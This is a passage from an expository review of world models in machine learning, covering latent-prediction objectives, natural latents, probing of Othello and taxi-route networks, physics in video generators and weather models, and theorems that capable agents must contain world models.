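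The encoder affects both the prediction and the target in the latent error, so training can lower the error by changing the target. In the extreme case, every latent state collapses to the same constant. This cannot happen with the reconstruction error, because its target is the real picture.

Developers prevent total collapse with extra training terms, but recent work suggests that milder forms remain. *Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining* reports that the prediction error of JEPA-style models drops quickly early in training, while their latent states are still useless for other tasks. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) describe what they call "physical representation laziness" in models that have not collapsed, especially in environments where a lot is moving (*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*). A low latent prediction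 error is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept the right details.

Xing and colleagues also state a theorem that if the encoder and decoder nearly undo each other, the latent error is at most the reconstruction error plus a small constant. Good reconstruction would then guarantee good latent prediction, but not the reverse. The theorem needs another condition. An encoder that multiplies every pixel value by ten and a decoder that divides by ten undo each other perfectly, yet the latent error is ten times the reconstruction error. If there is a limit on how much the encoder can stretch distances, a weaker inequality holds and the same one-way conclusion follows.

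A model can reconstruct pictures well on average and still lose details that matter. Suppose each door had a small light that showed whether the door was locked, and the light covered 100 of the 65,536 pixels in the robot's picture. Getting the light wrong would affect 0.15% of the picture, much less than getting the sunlight wrong. Latent prediction could also lose the light, because the robot cannot predict the light's colour before turning the corner, so an encoder that ignores the light has a lower error.

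The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Xing and colleagues accept that a model can plan in latent space and insist only that it learn from observations. Their proposed architecture does both, and *PAN* (2025), which describes a system built on it, reports that the training error fell smoothly. This shows that the method can be trained at scale, but not that it keeps the right details. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) agrees with LeCun that the goal is not to predict exact pixels, but it values reconstruction as a way to trace what a compressed state contains. It concludes that only testing can show how much reconstruction matters. A developer can get part of this benefit without taking a side, by training a decoder afterwards and checking whether it can recover the light.

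### Abstractions for nearly any purpose

In the approaches above, which details matter depends on the rewards, the policies or the training error. But people with very different aims find it useful to talk about temperature, which suggests that some abstractions are useful to almost everyone. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a mathematical account of when this happens.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity in the agent's model, and their variables may be quite different. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

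- Mediation: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so that $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions for a gas that has reached equilibrium in a container. Measuring any sizeable region gives the same temperature, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing about one region from the detailed motions in a distant one.

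The main theorem is that if $\Lambda$ is a natural latent, Alice can work it out from any variable Bob uses that also satisfies mediation. This is because Bob's variable must contain all the information shared by the two parts, and $\Lambda$ consists entirely of shared information. The converse also holds. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his variable, so Alice is guaranteed to be able to work out $\Lambda$ only if she can do so from each of them.

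Whether the door is locked is a natural latent. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the results of two pushes, with the robot closing the door in between if it opens. Each push reveals whether the door is locked, and once we know that, one result doesn't help us predict the other. Any model that predicts both pushes correctly and explains the connection between them must represent the lock's state in some form, even if it has no variable with that name.

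This also makes precise how such an abstraction suits many purposes. Someone who has observed $X_1$ can keep only $\Lambda$ without losing any information about $X_2$. The two parts can also be the same system at different times. If some of its features last while others scramble quickly, only the lasting ones help predict the distant future.

The theorems tolerate small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always agree, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias can work out Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits.

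The guarantee doesn't cover many pairs of variables, because they have no natural latent, even approximately. An exact one requires a quantity that both parts always share and that accounts for everything they have in common. The error bounds also get worse as the number of parts grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend combining observations into larger batches. With sticky doors, for instance, one push leaves an average of 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the lock, while five pushes leave about 0.002.

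Alice and Bob must also already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and two learned models with different errors may not agree on these. Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of mind to converge on natural latents because these are compact and easy to recover from partial information, but this is an intuition they do not prove. Their theorems also do not include actions, so an abstraction that suits an observer may not be enough for an agent that intervenes.

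Natural latents also leave out details found in only one place, because they contain only information that different parts of the world share. Some purposes depend on those details. For example, a crack in a single bolt can bring down a bridge, even if the rest of the bridge shows no sign of it.

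## What trained models learn about their world

A network can predict well because it has learned either the structure that produced its data or patterns that hold only in cases like its training examples. To tell which, researchers have mostly used small worlds whose structure they know, such as a board game, a street map or the orbit of a planet.

### Why good predictions leave the model open

Any finite set of observations fits many models. Suppose that measurements at $x = 1$, 2 and 3 give the values 1, 2 and 3. Both of these formulas fit perfectly:

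$$y = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = x + (x-1)(x-2)(x-3).$$

The extra term is zero at all three points, but at $x = 4$ the formulas predict 4 and 10. A fourth measurement there would rule out at least one of them, but another formula could pass through all four points and still be wrong elsewhere. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. A learning method therefore needs a preference, called its inductive bias, among models that fit the data equally well. In a neural network, this preference comes from the design and the training procedure, and developers often discover what it is only by testing.

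Another gap remains if the data come only from watching, and no amount of such data can close it. Suppose the light beside a door is either red or green, and the delivery robot's recordings show only the light and whether the door is locked.

| | Locked | Unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 41% | 9% |
| Green light | 9% | 41% |

When the light is green, the door is locked 18% of the time (9 out of 50). One explanation is that the light switch also works the lock, though not perfectly. Another is that the building's timetable controls both. At night, which makes up half the recordings, the light is red 90% of the time and, independently, the door is locked 90% of the time. By day, both figures are 10%. The share of recordings with a red light and a locked door is then $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 41%, and the other entries in the table match too.

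Suppose the robot presses the switch to turn the light green. If the switch controls the lock, the door will be locked 18% of the time. If the timetable controls both, the switch has no effect on the lock, and the door will be locked 50% of the time. A hidden influence like the timetable is called a confounder. A hundred presses at random times would almost certainly show which explanation is right, whereas a million more recordings would only make the 41% figure more precise.

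This is one side of a dispute about models that learn from video, described in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025). Optimists argue that predicting the next frame of a video requires some grasp of how objects move and fall. Sceptics answer that a model trained only on video cannot run experiments, so it has almost no way to separate causes from correlations. The door example supports the sceptics, because it shows that passive data can't guarantee that a network will learn the right explanation. But it doesn't show that the network will learn the wrong one, and many physical events, such as the fall of a dropped cup, have no hidden timetable behind them.

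### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence that networks can find hidden structure is the board representation inside Othello-GPT. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained this network only to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier ones (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board and turn over any line of the opponent's discs they trap, so the position depends on the whole game so far.

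The researchers then looked for the board in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a game. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the contents of each square from these activations, and it recovered the board with high accuracy. This alone shows only that the activations contain information about the board, so the researchers also altered the activations to match a different board. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which means the network was using the representation.

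At first only a non-linear probe worked. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, did poorly at telling black discs from white ones. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced this to the labels. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a black disc changes category every turn and no fixed set of weights can pick it out. A linear probe worked once the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty". A simple linear change to the activations was then enough to alter the predicted moves, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

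How much of the board a network learns depends on the games it is trained on. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) retested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on synthetic games and the other on championship games. The two had scored about equally on earlier tests. When the researchers forced unexpected but legal moves, the version trained on synthetic games still produced nearly perfect games, while the championship version failed immediately.

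### A street map from taxi directions

Vafa and colleagues ran their main experiment on Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them. Each training sequence listed the origin, the destination and the turns, such as "north" or "southwest". They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks through the city.

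All three networks did very well on the usual tests. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs.

Legal next moves are weak evidence that a model tracks the state of a game, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. A move is illegal only if its column is already full, so if each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

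The researchers therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from both. On a scale where the true map scores 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The researchers then tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. To fit the routes, the map needed flyovers and streets that were labelled northwest but ran east. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so scattered errors could not explain the result.

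The same weakness appeared when the researchers forced detours by replacing the network's chosen turn, at random points in a ride, with the legal turn it ranked lowest. When they replaced 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes about half the time when they replaced 75% of its turns.

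In September 2026, however, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the activations of the random-walk network. Their probe correctly identified 99.6% of intersections at least nine times out of ten. Given an intersection and a legal turn, another probe recovered the correct next intersection 89% of the time. They also edited the activations to move the taxi's encoded position to another intersection next to its destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network then chose the correct turn from the new position, which it never did without the edit.

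The network still gives impossible directions because it sometimes represents the wrong intersection as its current location. It stores about 4,500 intersections in 1,600 dimensions, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, a different intersection can become more active, and the network may output a turn that is legal only there. This happens mostly on long rides when the destination is still far away. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the impossible map.

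Beckmann and colleagues checked this explanation by adding the correct position signal after every move. The share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. A weak position signal is part of the problem, but more than a quarter of the rides with detours still failed. A wrong map and a lost position can both cause wrong turns, but the difference matters to developers because a network with a good map may need only a better way to track its position.

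### Orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which predicted their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. This law also answers questions that ellipses cannot, such as how strongly a planet of a given mass pulls on the sun.

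Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the Newtonian mechanics that explains them. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means they account for all the variation in the data.

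They then trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. If its predictions of position rested on Newton's law, it should have needed few examples to learn this. Instead its forces were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the network's answers. For one sample of solar systems, the result was

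$$F \propto \cos\big(\cos(2.19\, m_1)\big),$$

which doesn't depend on distance at all. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all wrong. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the same program to Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues used the same approach to find a clue to what networks learn instead. They further trained Othello networks to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The original training had rewarded legal moves, so distinguishing boards that allow the same moves would have helped little. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. This grouping helps the taxi network somewhat, because a turn chosen for the wrong intersection is often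 legal at the actual one.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that design choices kept the network from finding Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. The network had to learn from training that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it only partly learned such relationships. Liu and colleagues instead represented coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training positions to keep errors from building up.

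These changes produced Kepler's ellipses but not Newton's force. The remaining difference was how much of the past the network received. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's law gives the next position $\mathbf{r}_{t+1}$ from just the last two:

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\, \frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}_t}{\lVert \mathbf{r}_t \rVert^3},$$

where $M$ is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's present motion, and the last is the sun's pull. When the network received only two positions, a linear probe could read the force from its activations with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. When it received 100, the figure for the force fell to about 0.9, while the dimensions of the ellipse became readable at 0.998.

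Networks that received more past positions also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore pick the one that fits ellipses. Its predictions would fail if a passing star pulled the planet off its path, whereas the force law would still hold. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar situations. They knew in advance that two positions would be enough, which someone studying an unknown law would not know.

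### Physics in generated video

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether video models learn physical laws. The researchers simulated videos of balls rolling, falling and colliding, and trained networks to continue each video from its first three frames. The simulator provided the correct speed of each ball, so they could compare it with the ball's speed in the generated video.

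In the simplest case, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. For speeds and sizes within the training range, the average speed error was 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring speed in the videos. Outside that range, it was 0.427. Bigger networks and more data did not steadily reduce this error. For a medium-sized network, it was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

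Kang and colleagues found that the networks copied the nearest training example instead of applying a rule. They trained one network on fast balls moving in both directions, then showed it a slow ball moving right. Sometimes the ball turned round and moved left, apparently because the network had matched it to a training video of a ball going the other way. Another network learned from red balls and blue squares. When given a blue ball, it turned the ball into a square, and it changed the shape in all 1,400 tests that swapped colours and shapes.

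The network handled unfamiliar values better when its training data surrounded them. When a wide band of middle speeds was missing from the training data, the network sped balls up or slowed them down to match the speeds it had learned. With a narrower gap, it mostly predicted the missing speeds correctly. Training data for a robot's model should therefore extend beyond the conditions in which the robot will work.

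Motamed and colleagues tested commercial video generators on real scenes. Their test, Physics-IQ, consists of 396 recordings of 66 scenes, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. A model receives the start of a scene and generates the next five seconds. The score reflects how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much things move. Two real recordings of the same scene differ slightly, so the level of agreement between them counts as 100%.

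The best model in January 2025 scored 29.5%, and how realistic a model's videos looked was unrelated to its score. The models tested were generators from 2024, including the first version of OpenAI's Sora, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Six of the eight versions tested also received only a single picture, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so part of their error came from missing information rather than from what they had failed to learn.

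Newer tests are designed to show where models go wrong. *PhyGround* (2026) has people judge videos from eight recent generators against 13 physical laws in mechanics, fluids and optics. It scores each law separately, since an overall score can hide that a model handles collisions well and liquids badly. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) cites a revised version of Physics-IQ, called Physics-IQ Verified, so new scores may not be comparable with the 29.5%.

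### Storms that were missing from the training data

The same question matters more in weather forecasting, because the most damaging storms are also the rarest. Record-breaking storms provide few test cases, but researchers can create more by removing known storms from the training data. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained a weather model on data without the strongest cyclones, then tested its forecasts of such storms.

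The model did not forecast them accurately. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) lists the study among those that revealed substantial shortcomings and raised the concern that AI forecasts succeed only in conditions well represented in their training data. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) cites another study, in which conventional models outperformed AI models on record-breaking extremes. Conventional models solve equations of air motion that hold for storms of any strength.

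AI models can still do well on severe storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* tested three recent models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed a leading conventional system, by a larger margin near cyclones than worldwide. This fits the earlier result, because these models' training data still included strong storms. Together, the studies suggest that forecasters can trust an AI model more for a familiar kind of severe storm than for a record-breaking one.

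### More data or different data

Supporters of learned world models reply that the failures come from small networks and narrow data. Kang and colleagues' experiments partly support them. In a more complex simulation, each video showed a red ball and four objects chosen from eight types, which makes 70 combinations. The researchers kept ten combinations for testing. When they trained a network on six of the others, people judged 67% of the videos it generated of the test combinations physically implausible. With 60 combinations and ten times as many training videos, the figure fell to 10%. For a smaller network trained on the same 60 combinations, it was 24%.

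Size therefore helps a network recombine familiar parts, though it did not help with unfamiliar speeds. Far larger networks might do better, since the largest in these experiments had 456 million parameters, compared with 8 billion in the largest RoboJEPA model.

For the taxi networks, the kind of training data can matter more than the amount. Beckmann and colleagues compared networks trained on different routes. They used the hardest version of the detour test, which replaces 75% of the turns while there is still time to reach the destination.

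| Training routes | Network | Intersections identified reliably | Next intersection recovered | Detour test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Small | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | Large | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | Large | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks | Narrow | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |

The two large networks had the same design, but only the one trained on random walks learned an accurate map. Vafa and colleagues generated about three times as many random walks as routes with altered street lengths, which may explain part of the gap. But they also generated about ten times as many altered routes as shortest ones, and that made little difference. The narrow network had less than a quarter of the large one's width but handled detours better. The better probes used in the 2026 study thus change the conclusion only for the random-walk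 networks. They confirm that the networks trained on sensible routes largely lack an accurate map.

Changing what a network has to predict can also help. When Beckmann and colleagues trained the narrow network to predict its own next latent state as well as the next turn, the share of next intersections recovered rose from 82% to 95%, but success on the detour test barely changed.

Random walks probably help for the same reason that pressing the light switch at random times does. A driver who always takes the shortest route never shows what happens after a wrong turn. Random turns cover these cases and keep the streets in the data from depending on where the driver wants to go. A robot could collect such data itself by exploring.

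Even an agent that learns by interacting with its world can end up with an inaccurate model if it keeps repeating what already works. MuZero learns entirely from its own play, and He and colleagues found that its model was least accurate for actions it rarely chose. The taxi networks never chose a turn during training, but their data was varied. An agent can get that variety by exploring, or a developer can build it into the recordings. Exploring is safe for a simulated taxi, but a robot that tries random actions around people and breakable objects could cause harm.

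## What an agent's success proves about its model

The tests described so far start from a network's predictions or activations, while several theorems start from an agent's success. They imply that an agent that does well at enough different tasks must have learned an accurate model of its world, whatever its design or training. If so, the existence of such an agent would show that an accurate model of its world can be learned.

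### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results concerns regulators, which keep something steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, wanted to show that control requires building a model. In their set-up, the system is in some situation $s$, the regulator responds with an action $r$, and the two together determine an outcome. The regulator is optimal if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Entropy measures how varied the outcomes are and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

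To prove this, suppose that on cold days a regulator sometimes turns the heating on and sometimes leaves it off, and the two actions lead to different room temperatures. The regulator could make the outcomes less varied by more often choosing the action that leads to the more common temperature, so it is not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in one situation must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one without doing any worse. The simplest optimal regulator thus has one fixed response to each situation, so $r = h(s)$ for some function $h$.

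Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system, and conclude that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment. But $h$ is only a list of responses, such as "heat when cold", and it predicts nothing. The responses can even all be the same. If a well-insulated room stays at 20°C on the lowest heating setting in any weather, a regulator that never changes the setting is optimal, although it has no information about the weather. A heater that kept the room at 40°C every day would also have a perfect score, because entropy is lowest when the temperature is constant, whatever that temperature is.

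The title of Conant and Ashby's paper also overstates their theorem. They admitted that some optimal regulators are not models in their sense, and called these regulators unnecessarily complex. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in practice.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) offers a repaired version of the good regulator theorem that covers every successful regulator. An observer decides which situations count as good. If the agent can stay within them indefinitely from some starting point, the observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about which states of the environment are possible, and these beliefs change consistently as sensor readings arrive. The beliefs may be trivial, for example that any weather is possible. They also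 belong to the observer's description as much as to the agent. An agent's ability to keep one thing steady is therefore weak evidence that it has learned how its world works.

### The world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that robots could do without such models. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, describes mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices without a central store of knowledge. Each robot ran several activities in parallel, each linking perception directly to action. The University at Buffalo teaching notes *Brooks* (2003) sum up the method as using the world as its own model by continually sensing it. Brooks noted that critics often took him to reject representation altogether, in a passage quoted by *Intelligence without Representation*, a later historical review with almost the same title.

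An agent can do some tasks well by observing the world instead of predicting it. A delivery robot that looks at a door after every push doesn't need to predict whether it will open, and what it sees is never out of date. Virgo and colleagues point to many simulated organisms that perform their tasks with no apparent model. But an agent can observe only the present. A robot that has to decide whether to fetch a key before it sets off can't look at a door two floors away, so it has to decide before it can check.

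### How choices reveal a probability

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses commitments of this kind to prove a much stronger theorem than Conant and Ashby's. The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, the agent always sees the complete current state, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

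The agent receives goals and chooses actions. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a room and then pressing a button, and its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. A failure rate of $\delta$ means that, for every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or how it was trained.

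The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a door is never locked but sticks, so each push opens it with probability 0.8. The agent's goal is to push the door 50 times, closing it whenever it opens. Before starting, it must turn left to bet that the door will open at most $r$ times, or right to bet that it will open more than $r$ times. It succeeds if it completes the pushes and wins the bet.

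With $r = 39$, turning right is better, because the door opens more than 39 times with probability 58%. With $r = 40$, turning left is better, because the door opens at most 40 times with probability 56%. A perfect robot therefore switches its first turn from right to left between $r = 39$ and $r = 40$, and a researcher who knows this can estimate the probability that the door opens as 40/50, or 0.8. The researcher needs to see only the robot's first move for each value of $r$.

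An imperfect robot can take the worse bet when the two are nearly equally good. With a failure rate of 0.3, it could choose wrongly at $r = 39$ and $r = 40$, but not at 38 or 41, where the difference between the bets is too large. The estimate would then be between 0.78 and 0.82.

In general, if $P$ is the true probability of some transition and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate from the agent's choices, Richens and colleagues prove that

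$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{P(1-P)/(n-1)}$ is the standard deviation of the share of successes in $n-1$ trials. The agent's choices are therefore guaranteed to reveal about as much about the transition as watching it $n-1$ times would.

Even modest success at long tasks requires an accurate model, so a low failure rate matters less than one might expect. An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 451 has the same guaranteed model accuracy as one that achieves nine tenths of it on goals of depth 51.

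### Rare events

The bound is useful for common events but gives very little information about rare ones. The table gives its value for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1. The last column gives the goal depth at which the bound falls to half the true probability.

| True probability | Largest error at depth 51 | Error relative to true probability | Depth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 21% | 10 |
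| 0.1 | 0.063 | 63% | 81 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 210% | 881 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 670% | 8,881 |

At a probability of 0.01, the error can be twice the probability, so the agent's choices may be compatible with an event that never happens or one that happens 3% of the time. This ambiguity is real, not merely the result of a loose bound. If a push sets off an alarm 1% of the time, the chance of no alarm in 50 pushes is 61%. A perfect robot will always bet on the lower number of alarms, and so will a robot built for a world in which the alarm never sounds, so nobody could tell the two apart from these bets.

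Such an error can change a plan. Suppose the door always opens, a push takes 5 seconds and the detour takes 60, but an alarm causes a two-hour delay. The 1% risk of an alarm adds 72 seconds to the average time for pushing, so the detour is better. A planner that used the recovered model with the alarm left out would push. A developer would want a general agent to know about rare but serious accidents, and success on goals of moderate depth does not prove that it does.

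### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent must achieve its goals with its next action, nothing about the size of any transition probability can be inferred from its choices, even if the agent is perfect. Suppose a robot can open a door by pushing it or by using a motor. The robot only needs to know which action is more reliable, so it should use the motor whether the motor works with probability 0.9 and pushing with 0.8, or the motor with 0.2 and pushing with 0.1.

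This is consistent with Brooks's robots, which respond to what they sense now. It also helps explain why the good regulator theorem is weak. Nayebi (2026) observes in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that a constant policy can be enough for immediate control but fails once a task requires several coordinated steps.

Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can become general without learning a model, so "model-free" training cannot avoid this difficulty, even though it has no explicit objective of learning one. They tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where they trained agents on records of random actions. The theorem assumes competence at every goal, but every agent failed completely on some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This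 world is very small, and random actions are good training data, as the taxi networks showed, but the experiment suggests that the theorem's assumption is stronger than necessary.

### Average success and random choices

Nayebi confirmed this by proving a version that requires only low average regret over a specified set of bets. Low regret limits how often an agent can back the wrong side when one side is clearly more likely to win. If one side wins with probability 75% and the agent backs the other side a fraction $w$ of the time, its success rate falls from 0.75 to $0.75 - 0.5w$, a relative shortfall of $2w/3$. An average regret of 5% on such bets therefore means that the agent backs the wrong side at most 7.5% of the time.

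Nayebi's theorem also covers agents that choose at random, as many trained agents do. So does a proof in Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, which keeps the requirement of success at every goal. For bets on $n$ attempts, the bound becomes

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

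The guarantee requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two opposite bets wins half the time without knowing anything. With 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound is 0.12 when the true probability is 0.5 and 0.049 when it is 0.01. The second bound is almost five times the true probability, so random choice weakens the guarantee for rare events.

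Cifuentes also found much simpler bets that work for agents without randomness. The robot chooses between betting on a run of openings and betting on a run of failures. If a perfect robot prefers betting on seven openings in a row to betting on one failure, but prefers the failure to eight openings in a row, then the door opens with a probability between 0.797 and 0.812. With such bets, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

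### Hidden states and memory

The assumption that the agent sees everything is harder to remove. Cifuentes extends the theorem to partly hidden worlds, but states the goals in terms of the true states. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result is odd. Even if every state looks the same to the robot, it needs the probability that the door will open to choose its first turn. After that it can move at random, because the goal has no time limit, and it may succeed without ever detecting that it has. If the goals refer only to what the robot can observe, even a perfect agent may have no information about the hidden states.

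Nayebi instead asks what an agent must be able to predict about its own observations. Suppose the delivery robot's first push has a 75% chance of opening a door, but after a failed push the next has only a 25% chance. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way on whether the door will open, and its average shortfall is at least a third. To keep its regret low, the robot must therefore remember whether a push has already failed.

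Even perfect bets of this kind show only which outcome is more likely. A robot will bet that the door opens whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi adds bets in which the agent chooses between the door and a lottery with known odds. With ten lotteries at evenly spaced odds and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05. The theorem still guarantees only that the agent keeps the distinctions it is tested on.

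*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) tested the need for memory in a small simulated corridor that ends in a fork. The agent knows which branch leads to its goal, but in half the cases the controls for up and down are swapped, and it can discover this only by trying them. Guessing succeeds half the time. Over eight training runs, an agent without memory succeeded in 19% of cases, an agent that received its last few positions and actions in 88%, and an agent that was told whether the controls were swapped in 100%.

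The theory explains why the agent without memory could not exceed 50%. It scored much lower because of a training problem, which Yamin and colleagues attribute to contradictory lessons about the same position. They also looked for a record of the swapped controls in the activations of the agents with memory. They found none on the first visit to the fork, but after an agent had tried a branch and come back, a probe identified the controls at least 97% of the time.

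Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent's memory also contains enough information to reconstruct the local transition probabilities if the memory can predict the value of extra goals, each of which tests a prediction one step ahead. That condition is close to assuming the model, so this result adds less than the one about distinguishing the two sets of controls.

### New environments require causal knowledge

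Changing the environment, rather than the goal, also tests an agent's generality. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved the forerunner of the 2025 theorem for this case. An agent that keeps its regret low under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, which specifies what causes what in that environment. If the agent is perfect, the model is exact. In a demonstration on synthetic data, they recovered causal relations by observing how an agent's policy adapted.

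Richens and colleagues later showed that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new environments than to pursue new goals in a fixed one. Suppose pressing a button turns a light green and unlocks a door in the same time step. A robot can plan any task in the building using only the transition function, but it can't tell from that function whether the lock controls the light or the light's circuit controls the lock. If an electrician later wires the light to stay green, the robot needs to know which controls the other to predict whether the door will open.

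Even a perfect transition function can't answer some causal questions. Suppose pushing and pulling each open a door half the time. They may work on the same occasions or on opposite ones, and each action's probability of success is the same in both cases. A robot whose push has failed therefore can't infer from these probabilities whether a pull would have worked at that moment. Nayebi proves that success on the bets does not generally answer such questions either.

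### What the theorems do not establish

An agent may not consult the model that researchers can recover from its choices. For example, a robot could store a table with the correct first turn for each value of $r$. The table would not contain the number 0.8, but the change from right to left at 40 would encode it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows the policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

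An agent that handles every goal probably computes its answers from something more compact than a table, since Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, which makes a full table too large to store. But the proof needs only a small subset of the goals. For the world of 20 states and 5 actions at depth 51, this is on the order of 100,000 bets, which a computer could easily store. To show that an agent uses a model, researchers have to intervene on its internal workings, as they did when they altered Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

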